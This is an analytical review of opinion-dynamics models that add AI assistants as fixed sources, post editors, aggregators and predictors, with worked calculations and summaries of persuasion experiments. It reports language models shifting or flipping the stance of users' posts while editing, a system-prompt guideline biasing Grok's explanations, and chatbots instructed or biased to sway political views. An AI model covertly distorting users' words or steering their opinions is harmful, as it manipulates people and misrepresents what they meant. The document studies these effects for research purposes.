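In the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models, each person's final opinion is a weighted average with fixed weights, so if a fixed source moves by 0.02, nobody's final opinion can move by more than 0.02. In the four-person example, however, moving the source from 0.41 to 0.43 lowers Dina's and Emil's final opinions by 0.26, from 0.41 to 0.15, because Emil's weight on the source drops directly from a third to zero when the source passes 0.42.

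An arbitrarily small push can have a large effect. Suppose the four had started at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4201 and 0.5201, still with ε = 0.22 and no source. The gap between Emil and Faye is 0.2201, just above ε, so the group splits into camps at 0.15 and about 0.47. If something moves Emil to 0.2001 before the discussion begins, he and Faye can influence each other, and all four eventually agree at about 0.31. A cap on the influence of each conversation therefore can't rule out a large effect in this model unless we also know that nobody is near such a threshold.

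The outcome also jumps when ε changes. In the original four-person group without a source, only four values of ε matter. Below 0.1, everyone ignores everyone else. From 0.1 there are two camps, and from 0.3 everyone agrees. At 0.4 and again at 0.5, the path to agreement changes. Changing ε between these values has no effect. Molignini (2025), in *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, proves that for any starting opinions only finitely many values of ε matter, so the outcome always changes in steps as ε increases.

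The steps can go in either direction. Hegselmann writes in *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (2023) that he and Krause "completely overlooked" this in 2002, when they took the transitions between many groups, two camps and consensus to be smooth. In the most dramatic case, a consensus breaks down when ε gets larger. Finding every step requires exact fractions, because rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can put a person on the wrong side of the threshold.

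Small random differences can also affect the outcome in very large populations. *Complex Transitions of the Bounded Confidence Model* (Deffuant, 2024) simulates a continuous distribution of opinions instead of individual people. For some values of ε, two large camps move slowly towards a group in the centre. The first camp to get within range merges with that group, and the other stays separate. Random changes of at most 0.1% to the number of people at each starting opinion near the centre were enough to decide which camp merged.

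Real people probably don't have such a sharp cut-off. In an example with three people and one source, *Multidimensional Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2026) replaces the cut-off with a weight that declines steadily with distance, and the transition between outcomes becomes smooth. Proskurnikov and Tempo report that small random disturbances to people's opinions can break up the lasting camps and bring everyone close to consensus, though disagreement returns if people are sometimes influenced by others outside their range. So the exact positions of the jumps mean little for a real population. The possibility of a jump is harder to dismiss, since it requires only that people's attention falls steeply at some distance.

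### Discounting, rejecting and copying

With biased assimilation, people discount distant opinions without ignoring them. In *A Multi-Agent Model for Polarization under Confirmation Bias in Social Networks* (Alvim, Amorim and colleagues, 2021), each person moves by the average, over all the people they hear, of

(influence of j on i) × (1 − |xⱼ − xᵢ|) × (xⱼ − xᵢ)

The middle factor is the discount. With influence at its maximum of 1, someone 0.1 away has a pull of 0.09, someone 0.5 away a pull of 0.25, and someone 0.9 away a pull of 0.09. Only a person at the opposite end of the scale has no pull. Polarization therefore vanishes in the long run if everyone can influence everyone else through some chain of people, unless every person starts at either 0 or 1.

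Alvim and colleagues prove that if disagreement does not vanish, either part of the group is cut off or somebody influences others more than others influence them. In one of their examples, six people disagree about whether vaccines are safe. Two of them, on opposite sides, influence others but listen to nobody, and the disagreement shrinks but never ends. Proskurnikov and Tempo mention another nonlinear version of the DeGroot model designed to explain polarization.

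Repulsion, or signed influence, means that people react against those they dislike. Researchers dispute how often this happens. *Friedkin-Johnsen Model for Opinion Dynamics on Signed Graphs* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measures opinions from −1 to 1 and gives every tie a sign, +1 for friends and −1 for opponents. Each person repeatedly moves to the average of their own private opinion, their friends' opinions, and their opponents' opinions with the sign reversed. On a scale from 0 to 1, an opponent at 0.8 therefore has the same effect as a friend at 0.2.

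Two people with private opinions of 0.6 and 0.9 settle at 0.70 and 0.80 if they are friends, and at about 0.43 and 0.73 if they are opponents. In the second case, the first person goes from mildly in favour to mildly against because the other is strongly in favour. Opinions still settle in the long run, but a person's final opinion is no longer a mixture of everyone's private opinions, since some of the weights are negative. An opponent's opponent has the same effect as a friend.

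In other versions, people move directly away from their opponents, which drives opinions apart faster. If two opponents at 0.45 and 0.55 each move away by a quarter of the gap at every step, the gap grows by half each time, and after six steps they are at 0 and 1, the ends of the scale.

In the voter model, everyone is either for (1) or against (0), and at each step a randomly chosen person copies someone they hear, with the weights in W as the probabilities. A group that would reach consensus in the DeGroot model eventually becomes unanimous here too, but which side wins is random. The probability that everyone ends up in favour is the sum of the influence weights π of those who were in favour at the start. In the earlier group of Ana, Ben and Cara, Ben's weight is 0.5, so if only he is in favour at the start, there is an even chance that all three will end up in favour. In the DeGroot model,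 the same start leads all three to an opinion of 0.5.

In the voter model, a single person who never changes their mind eventually wins over everyone else, however large the group, because opinions stop changing only when everyone agrees with that person. If two such people hold opposite opinions, the group never settles. If everyone is also equally likely to copy anyone else, a change from k to k + 1 supporters of one side among the other people is as likely as the change back. Over a long period, every number of supporters among them, from none to all, is therefore equally common.

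## Ways to represent an assistant in an opinion model

Researchers have added AI assistants to the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models in ways that differ mainly in where the assistant's position comes from. Some keep that position constant, like the editorial line of the newspaper in the earlier example. Others let the assistant rewrite what people say to one another, learn its position from its own users, or predict a separate position for each user. The choice matters for any limit on influence, because an assistant that only shifts a population's opinions in one model can make them nearly unanimous in another.

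### A fixed source

The simplest assistant is an extra member of the group whom everyone hears and who hears nobody. *Boundary-Value Friedkin-Johnsen Dynamics and Influence-Based Centralities on Networks* (2026) studies the general case, in which the opinions of some fully stubborn members spread through everyone else. Suppose there is one such member, the assistant, with position a. Each person gives it the same assistant weight β, which is its share of the social part of their update. The DeGroot model becomes

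x(t+1) = (1 − β)W x(t) + βa

Subtracting a from both sides shows that each person's distance from a is 1 − β times a weighted average of everyone's distances at the previous step. The largest distance therefore shrinks to at most 1 − β times its previous value at each step, so everyone's opinion converges to a for any β > 0. With β = 0.01, half the gap closes in about 69 steps, since 0.99⁶⁹ ≈ 0.5. That takes about ten weeks if a step is a day and nearly six years if it is a month.

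Everyone can end at a even if most people don't use the assistant. If Ben gives it a weight of 0.01 and Ana and Cara give it none, all three still end at a, but closing half the gap takes about 140 steps. If only Ana uses it, with the same weight, this takes about 280 steps, because she has half of Ben's influence.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model, with the same λ for everyone, becomes

x(t+1) = λx(0) + (1 − λ)[(1 − β)W x(t) + βa]

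To find the assistant's influence share, suppose that the weights are balanced, meaning that each column of W sums to 1, as each row does. Nobody then receives more attention in total than anyone else, so averaging W x over the group gives the same number as averaging x. Write x̄ for the settled average and x̄(0) for the starting average. Once opinions have stopped changing, averaging both sides of the equation gives

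x̄ = λx̄(0) + (1 − λ)(1 − β)x̄ + (1 − λ)βa

Moving the x̄ terms to the left leaves x̄ multiplied by 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − β), which equals λ + (1 − λ)β. So

x̄ = [λx̄(0) + (1 − λ)βa] / [λ + (1 − λ)β]

and the share is whatever multiplies a:

influence share = (1 − λ)β / (λ + (1 − λ)β)

For λ = 0.3 and β = 0.05, this is 0.035 / 0.335, or about 0.104, so an assistant that gets a twentieth of everyone's social attention supplies about a tenth of the long-run average opinion. If the population starts at an average of 0.5 and the assistant's position is 0.8, the average settles at about 0.531.

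The random walks that explained lasting disagreement also explain why the share is larger than β. At each step, a walk stops at somebody's starting opinion with probability 0.3, stops at the assistant with probability 0.035, and otherwise moves on and may meet the assistant later. These probabilities are the same wherever the walk is, so 0.035 / 0.335, or about 10%, of all walks end at the assistant in any network, balanced or not. Balance affects only where the other 90% end, and in a balanced network they are spread evenly over everyone's starting opinions.

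| Stubbornness λ | Share when β = 0.01 | Share when β = 0.05 | Share when β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

An error in λ can distort an estimate as much as an error in β. If people's true stubbornness is 0.1 and we assume 0.3, we underestimate the share by a factor of three.

In this model the assistant shifts opinions more than it narrows their spread. With λ = 0.3, β = 0.05 and a = 0.8, Ana, Ben and Cara settle at 0.374, 0.486 and 0.689, instead of 0.336, 0.453 and 0.659. Each opinion rises by 0.03 or 0.04, but the variance falls by only about 5%.

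The main weakness of the fixed source is that real assistants don't have one position. Their answers depend on how the user phrases the question and what the user has already said, and a flattering assistant would have a different a for each person. The weight β is also constant in this model, whereas under bounded confidence it would fall to zero for anyone whose opinion is too far from a.

### An editor between people

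People also use assistants to polish what they say to each other. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered users a button to improve their posts. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured how such editing affects the opinions in a post, then built a model in which the assistant sits between the writer and the reader.

Researchers gave nine language models human-written texts on 13 contested topics and asked for a draft or an improved version that kept the user's voice and meaning. Eight of the models had downloadable weights, and the ninth was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Nearly every model shifted the opinions expressed in the texts in a consistent direction on nearly every topic. For example, Google's gemma-3-12b-it moved posts towards "in favour" on abortion,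 feminism, action on climate change, Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, but towards "against" on atheism.

Sometimes the edited post took the opposite stance. When gemma-3-12b-it improved posts against feminism, classifiers scored 61% of the results as in favour, but they scored only 0.4% of the improved posts in favour as against. For gpt-5.6-luna the figures were 19% and 0.9%. In one case a model turned a sarcastic post that called climate change a hoax into a sincere warning about thinning ice. Tsirtsis and colleagues left the flipped posts out of their main analysis because the classifiers make mistakes (they were right about 82% of the human-written posts on feminism) and few users would publish a post that contradicted their own view. They found similar biases when they put the flipped posts back.

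Auditors can detect these biases only moderately well by asking the models for their views. The correlation between the opinion a model expressed directly and the bias of its edits was 0.41, and on atheism the two pointed in opposite directions.

In the model, f(x) is the opinion that readers perceive when the writer's opinion is x:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ)[wᵢ₁f(x₁(t)) + … + wᵢₙf(xₙ(t))]

In their mathematical analysis, Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that f is linear, f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν, with m between 0 and 1. The editor leaves the neutral opinion ν unchanged and pulls other opinions towards it with strength 1 − m. With m = 0.95 and ν = 0.8, a writer whose opinion is 0.4 appears to hold an opinion of 0.42.

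Putting this f into the equation turns the social part of the update into mW x(t) + (1 − m)ν, which is the same as a fixed source with β = 1 − m and a = ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues call the editor an "invisible neighbor". When λ = 0.3, an editor that moves every post a twentieth of the way to ν has an influence share of 0.104, even though nobody has asked for its opinion.

When only some people use the assistant, the two representations differ in whom it acts on. A fixed source acts on the people who consult it, while an editor acts on the people who read its users' posts, some of whom may never have used an assistant.

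Their Proposition 3.2 gives the equilibrium shift, which is the difference between the opinions x̃ that people settle on with the editor and the opinions x* that they settle on without it:

x̃ − x* = (1 − m)(I − m(I − Λ)W)⁻¹(I − Λ)(ν − W x*)

The last bracket is the gap between the neutral point and what each person would hear from others without the editor. The factor I − Λ reduces this gap for stubborn people, the inverse adds what people then pass on to one another, and 1 − m is the strength of the edit. So the same editor can push a person's opinion up in one circle of friends and down in another.

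Proposition 3.3 compares the shift in the average opinion with the one-off bias, which is the shift that the editor causes before people influence one another. For the straight-line editor the one-off bias is (1 − m)(ν − x̄(0)). If everyone is equally stubborn and the weights are balanced, then

shift in average opinion = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias

Social influence enlarges the bias whenever m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. With m = 0.95, λ = 0.3, ν = 0.8 and a starting average of 0.5, the one-off bias is 0.015 and the final shift is 0.031, about twice as large. The final shift equals the influence share times ν − x̄(0). The multiplier grows as the edits get fainter, approaching (1 − λ)/λ, which is 2.3 when λ = 0.3 and 9 when λ = 0.1.

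Real edits don't follow a straight line, so Tsirtsis and colleagues also fitted a curve to the measured posts for each topic and ran the model on part of the Twitter network (about 81,000 users and 1.8 million follower links). They assumed that gemma-3-12b-it edited every post written by 60% of the users. On abortion, the long-run average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the average one-off bias. It was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the editor favoured the smaller side.

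The multiplier of 8.9 is the largest across the settings tested, and the straight-line formula would need λ of about 0.1 or less to produce one that large. The network and the edits came from data, but the stubbornness and the starting opinions did not. Nobody in the simulation rejected an edit. In some runs the average opinion settled but individual opinions never did.

An audit of X's "Explain this post" button suggests that a platform can choose the neutral point. Tsirtsis and colleagues used X's published instructions to have its model, Grok, explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, which produced 1,170 claims. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. The asymmetry came from one guideline, which asked for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives". Without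 that guideline, the bias was no longer statistically significant. The posts date from 2016 and cover only abortion. A shorter conference version of *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* likewise reports that simple changes to a model's instructions control its editing biases.

A straight line with slope m below 1 always draws opinions together, but some language models push them apart. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how opinions change when simulated people express them through a language model. GPT models exaggerated both sides equally, Llama shifted all opinions downwards, and Claude exaggerated mainly the negative side. The lopsided distortions accumulated into a confident but wrong consensus in DeGroot populations, while stubbornness offset most of the distortion in Friedkin-Johnsen populations.

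### An aggregator that learns from its users

The assistant's position so far has come from outside the population. But developers train assistants on what people write, so the position may itself be an average of people's opinions. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add such an aggregator to the DeGroot model. In the notation used here, with the same β for everyone, its rules are

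a(t+1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)[α₁x₁(t) + … + αₙxₙ(t)]

x(t+1) = (1 − β)W x(t) + βa(t)

The training weights α sum to 1 and determine how much each person's opinion counts in the training data. They may be unequal because some people write more or are more visible online. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the assistant updates. At ρ = 1 it would never update, making it the same as the fixed source. The assistant's initial opinion is the α-weighted average of everyone's initial opinions.

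Under mild conditions on the network, everyone still eventually reaches the same opinion. Theorem 1 gives this consensus exactly, as a weighted average of people's starting opinions. The assistant adds no opinion of its own, but it changes the weights, which have two parts. One is α itself, because the assistant's first output averages the starting opinions before anyone has discussed them. The other is the influence people gain through the network, altered by the assistant's repeated retraining on opinions that the network has already changed.

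The table applies the theorem to Ana, Ben and Cara, who start at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, with β = 0.05.

| Assistant | Ana's weight | Ben's weight | Cara's weight | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| Trained on all three equally, ρ = 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.477 |
| Trained on all three equally, ρ = 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.488 |
| Trained only on Cara, ρ = 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.529 |
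| Trained only on Cara, ρ = 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.696 |

Acemoglu and colleagues treat opinions as equally reliable estimates of some fact, so their ideal is the plain average of the starting opinions, here 0.5. They call the distance from it the learning gap. Equal training helps because it offsets Ben's extra influence, and it helps more when the assistant updates slowly and so keeps more of its first, undistorted sample. A slow assistant that starts from a biased sample also keeps the bias for longer, as the last row shows. (Their Theorem 2 concerns how the speed of updating affects learning when the network is uncertain.)

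They then divide the population into a majority and a minority who mostly listen to their own side. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority and both rely equally on the assistant. If more than 80% of the training weight falls on the majority, the consensus is always further from the ideal than it would be without the assistant, and the gap grows as the groups become more segregated. Favouring the minority in training doesn't reliably fix this. When people rely on the assistant only a little, doing so helps at intermediate levels of segregation but does harm at low and high levels.

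Comparing global with local aggregators requires two topics and two groups of people. Each group has first-hand information about a different topic, such as its own health system. Each topic has a local aggregator, which learns only from the informed group and which that group trusts more than the other group does. Learning is then better on both topics than with no aggregator. Replacing the two local aggregators with a single global one makes learning worse on at least one topic, because the global aggregator uses the same training weights for both, and weights that suit one topic don't suit the other.

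I think the advantage of local aggregators is less general than it sounds, and that it comes more from the global assistant's uniform training weights than from its size. The model assumes that each local aggregator learns from exactly the right people. It also rules out a global assistant that gives more weight to doctors on medicine and to farmers on soil, which a developer would at least try to build.

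The aggregator model also can't represent a loss of diversity. It doesn't include stubbornness, so all disagreement eventually disappears with or without the assistant, and the assistant changes only the final opinion. The learning gap has no meaning for questions of values, because there is no fact to estimate.

### A predictor that retrains on the opinions it shapes

Recommendation systems predict what each user thinks or likes and then show content to match. The content affects the user's opinion, which becomes training data for the next prediction. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, combine this loop with the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Let p be a person's susceptibility to the platform, from 0 to 1. (Wu and colleagues call it β, but it is a different quantity from the assistant weight.) If q(t) is the column of predictions in round t, the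 round has three steps:

1. The platform's content shifts each person's starting point to s(t) = (1 − p)x(0) + p q(t).
2. People discuss the question until they settle at x(t) = V s(t), where V is the Friedkin-Johnsen table from before.
3. The platform observes the settled opinions and retrains. If its predictions are perfect, q(t+1) = x(t).

A perfect predictor makes Ana less attached to the view she originally held, even though it only shows her what she already thinks. Her opinion after a discussion already includes some of what Ben and Cara think, and the platform feeds that opinion back to her as her new starting point.

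The size of the effect is easy to work out when everyone has the same λ and p. Once predictions and opinions have both stopped changing, x satisfies

x = λ[(1 − p)x(0) + p x] + (1 − λ)W x

Moving the term in p to the left and dividing by 1 − pλ turns this into an ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen equilibrium with a lower stubbornness:

λ′ = (1 − p)λ / (1 − pλ)

| Susceptibility p | Effective stubbornness λ′ when λ = 0.3 | Where Ana, Ben and Cara settle | Gap between Ana and Cara |
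|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.336, 0.453, 0.659 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.383, 0.462, 0.593 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.450, 0.472, 0.506 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.472, 0.475, 0.478 | 0.006 |

Wu and colleagues prove general versions of these results. If everyone has the same number of contacts and the same susceptibilities, the variance of settled opinions always falls as p rises, while the mean stays where it started. As p approaches 1, the population approaches consensus, even though everyone is somewhat stubborn. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, stresses that this happens even with perfectly accurate predictions. Consensus is complete only in the limit, though, and at p = 0.5 about two thirds of the gap between Ana and Cara remains.

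The predictor lowers stubbornness, so it also makes people more vulnerable to every other source. If the same population hears a fixed source with β = 0.05, putting λ′ into the influence share formula raises the source's share from 0.10 to 0.19 when p = 0.5, and to 0.54 when p = 0.9. Wu and colleagues prove something similar for a platform that always makes the same prediction for one person and accurate predictions for the rest. The platform's effect on other people grows with their peers' susceptibility to it. An experiment run without the predictor would therefore underestimate a source's influence when the predictor is present.

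A platform can also connect people who never speak. In the ELLIS account's example, a shopper looks at five products and buys a laptop, and the platform then recommends that laptop to a stranger who looks at the same five. In the model, the platform observes only some people and predicts that everyone else holds their average opinion. So someone who uses the platform still absorbs other people's opinions, even if they ignore all their friends.

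Wu and colleagues tested the theory in simulations based on two social networks. One consisted of 1,789 Yelp users who had reviewed the same oyster restaurant, with their star ratings as starting opinions. At maximum susceptibility to the platform, the variance fell almost to zero over repeated retraining, both with perfect prediction and with three cruder methods. Only the network and the starting opinions were real, so these simulations don't measure how susceptible people are.

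The model describes a recommendation platform and fits an assistant only if the assistant adapts to each user's opinion. Such an assistant resembles the flatterer that polarized the five people at the beginning, except that it repeats people's opinions back without exaggerating them, which leads to homogenization. The model also assumes that the platform has exact data on everyone's opinions and does not change the friendship network.

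### Feedback that makes people too confident

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the feedback loop between people and language models can entrench false beliefs. Unlike the models above, theirs tracks how sure people are as well as what they think. In it, N − 1 people and one assistant estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking their own measurements, and at every step the assistant pools people's beliefs and reports the result back to them. The people don't talk to each other.

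Evidence is counted more than once because people treat the assistant's report as independent, although it already contains their own beliefs, and the assistant then learns from their strengthened beliefs. Let τ₁ be how far the assistant trusts each person and τ₂ how far each person trusts the assistant, where 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. Each round trip from people to the assistant and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by (N − 1)τ₁τ₂. If this factor is at most 1, everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, the weight of old evidence grows faster than new measurements can arrive, and the probability of reaching the truth is zero.

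With 100 people, trust only slightly above 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues ran the model 15 times at each of several values. At 0.9 the runs converged to the truth, while at 1.1 every run converged to a wrong number with high confidence. They caution that a very large population doesn't automatically cross the threshold, because people give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

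They also simulated the loop with language models. GPT-4.1-Nano played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and also played an authority that read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, the average opinion started near 0.5 and ended around 0.9, which equal averaging could not produce, so the language model must have done more than pool opinions. Since one model played every part, the simulation can't separate the model's tendencies from how real people would behave.

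The usage data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and a site that gave access to ChatGPT's models. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over time, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. They also checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which would have learned from more recent human data. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches, though other measures gave mixed results for one switch. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after a switch, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

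Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and aren't certain why the drops occurred. People might have used the new versions for different tasks. The concepts that people type into a chatbot are also a poor measure of how much their opinions differ, since two users can ask about abortion in the same words and hold opposite views on it.

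## What experiments show about how far assistants move opinions

The earlier examples used invented values for the assistant's weight (0.05) and its position a. Measuring these values requires experiments on people. In the usual design, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, researchers randomly assign them to talk with an assistant or to a control group, and everyone rates the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards. One point on this scale is 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1.

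### Assistants told to persuade

Nearly all the large experiments use assistants instructed to change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Each model received a stance to argue for and one of eight persuasion strategies. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's stance, or 15.2 points if they had disagreed with it at the start. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

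The size of the effect depended on choices a developer can make. Assistants instructed simply to be persuasive moved people by 8.3 points, and those instructed to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the participant added less than half a point. Participants who only read a 200-word persuasive message moved by about 7 points, so most of the effect didn't require a conversation.

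Lin and colleagues found much smaller effects on the choice between presidential candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary in *Nature* on both sets of experiments. Support for the candidate the model backed rose by 2 or 3 points, and about a third of the increase remained a month later. On a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. People presumably had firmer views about Trump than about psychedelics, so one value of β won't fit every question.

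Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with human persuaders on ten UK policy issues. The models moved people's opinions by about 13.9 points. The best human group, elite debaters who had practised against the model that beat them, moved them by 9.7. When the researchers limited the models to human message length and speed, the models' effect fell by 4.2 points, making them no better than the debaters, and the number of checkable claims in each conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. An assistant's persuasive effect therefore depends partly on how much it writes, which its developer controls.

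How far an assistant moves opinions also depends on what users believe about it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) covered 60 issues on which AI had been persuasive in earlier work. Disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more, while a simpler label made little difference. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions, and succeeded less often after they had read that it was politically biased. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). An assistant that people think is neutral may have more influence than one they have been warned about.

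None of this shows that assistants can push people further in the direction they already lean, as the flatterer in the first section did. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a two-wave experiment with 1,968 people in which GPT-4 made political attitudes weaker but not stronger. But strength is different from position, since someone can stay at 0.8 while becoming less sure, and a model that records only x would miss that change.

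### A study in which people barely moved

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues recruited 266 Americans to debate one of 50 controversial topics with GPT-4o for at least ten minutes. The researchers told the chatbot to argue against the participant's view. One group talked to a standard chatbot and another to one that knew details such as their age, education and general views. A control group read a single opposing statement and could search the web.

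| Group | Average change in people's ratings (5-point scale) | Average change in the chatbot's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.75 | none |
| Standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalized chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

After adjusting for topic, the standard chatbot added 0.12 to the change in people's ratings and the personalized one added 0.18. Neither difference was statistically significant.

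The control group explains much of the difference between this result and those of the large experiments. People in that group also read an opposing argument, so the comparison measures only what a conversation adds to a written statement. The extra 0.12 on a scale from 1 to 5 is about 3 points out of 100. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations added 2.9 points over written messages with one model and 3.6 with another. The smaller study had only about 80 people in each group, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −5 to +12 points, so it can't rule out a large effect.

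There is another obstacle to getting β from these figures. Jiang and colleagues measured the size of each change and ignored its direction, so a person who moved away from the chatbot counts the same as a person who moved towards it. (Their sample is also a little uncertain. They give it as 259 after exclusions, but the three groups add up to 249.)

After each debate, the researchers showed the chatbot the transcript and asked it to rate its agreement with the topic. The average gap between the chatbot's opinion and the participant's had fallen from 3.5 to 1.7, mostly because the chatbot had moved. A fixed source never moves, so if an assistant gives way as the conversation goes on, its opinion a depends partly on the user's own opinion, and the model should include that.

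### Ordinary use

Persuasion experiments measure how far an assistant could move people's opinions if a developer or campaign gave it a side to argue, so their results suit a worst-case calculation. A population model of an everyday assistant needs the effect of ordinary use, in which someone asks for a summary or an explanation and nobody has told the assistant what to argue. Researchers in these experiments also set the assistant's position, *a*, by instruction, so the results don't show where an assistant stands by default.

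There is little evidence on ordinary use. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which popular chatbots' summaries, written in reply to simple questions about historical events, shifted people's social and political opinions. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, adds that this happened even when the questions were neutral and the information was accurate. The study is relevant to ordinary use because the lean came from the chatbots' default answers, but it tested the effect of reading summaries rather than having a conversation.

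Two other studies fall between tests of ordinary use and tests of persuasion. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, had 336 people decide whether to change US defence spending with the help of a chatbot that was either neutral or framed the same content in terms of particular values. The framing alone changed people's budgets significantly. At the University of Washington, 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talked with versions of ChatGPT, some of them politically biased, about obscure issues such as covenant marriage, according to GeekWire's *AI chatbots sway political opinions but education could offer protection*. The biased versions often worked by changing how a topic was framed, and UW News reported the effect in *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* (2025).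 Because researchers built the bias into these chatbots, the results show that a lean without open argument can move people, but not which way or how far the assistants people actually use lean.

People also use assistants to write, and a writing assistant can influence its user without addressing them. In 2023 Jakesch and colleagues had people write about social media with help from a language model set up either to favour social media or to oppose it. People tended to take the model's side in their text, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had shifted the same way. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, cite the experiment as a sign that people can adopt a model's framing without noticing.

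A writing assistant can therefore influence writers as well as their readers. The editor model of Tsirtsis and colleagues includes only the effect on readers, so it underestimates the assistant's total effect if the writer's opinion also moves.

### Whether writing and views become more alike

The measurements in Sourati and colleagues' review, which appeared in a journal section labelled "Opinion", cover less than its argument does, and the clearest ones concern text. When people used language models to polish Reddit posts, news articles, academic abstracts and personal essays, the texts became more similar in complexity, and it became harder to predict the writer's politics, personality, gender or age from them. In experiments on creative work, people with help from ChatGPT produced more ideas, in more detail, but their ideas were more alike.

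Researchers also gave GPT-3.5 questionnaires on values and morality 1,000 times, with settings that maximized the variety of its answers. The answers still varied much less than those of people from different cultures, and they were closest to the answers typical of rich Western democracies. This bears directly on a, because a source whose answers vary so little behaves more like the single shared adviser of the first section than like a crowd of separate ones. However, GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and its questionnaire answers may differ from what it says in conversation.

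Sourati and colleagues' larger claim is an argument that people absorb the models' common phrasing and views, that what people write then becomes training data, and that each round narrows human thought a little further. They acknowledge that some standardization helps people coordinate, and that nobody has done the long-term studies needed to track changes in how people reason. None of the experiments they describe followed the spread of opinions in a population over time.

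Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, go further and blame the chatbot's single voice for making users' work, beliefs and opinions more alike. Their article reviews existing research and reports no new data. They propose showing users several personas with different perspectives at once. In an opinion model, this would replace the single position a with several. Whether this preserved more disagreement would depend on how far apart the positions were and which ones users listened to.

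### From a shift in points to a rough β

To convert an experimental effect into an assistant weight, go back to the fixed-source model with stubbornness λ. During the experiment a participant hears the assistant but not their friends, so the social average in the equation is simply their own opinion x. The assistant then moves them by (1 − λ)β(a − x). Writing s for (1 − λ)β gives

s = shift / (a − x), and β = s / (1 − λ)

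The pull s is the fraction of the distance to the assistant's position that one conversation closes. The experiment measures s, but calculating β also requires a value for λ. The influence share can be found without first calculating β, because the earlier formula becomes s / (λ + s).

The distance a − x is also an assumption. Suppose the assistant argues for full agreement, a = 100, and participants start at 50 on average. For their first ten issues, Hackenburg and colleagues chose statements with moderate support. The 9.4 points from 2025 then give s = 0.19, which is close to the invented value of one fifth in the first section. The table uses λ = 0.3.

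| Effect used | Shift in points | Pull s | Assistant weight β | Influence share if it recurs at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuaders on UK policy, 2026 | 13.9 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| AI persuaders on UK policy, 2025 | 9.4 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| AI persuaders on US presidential candidates | 2.5 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

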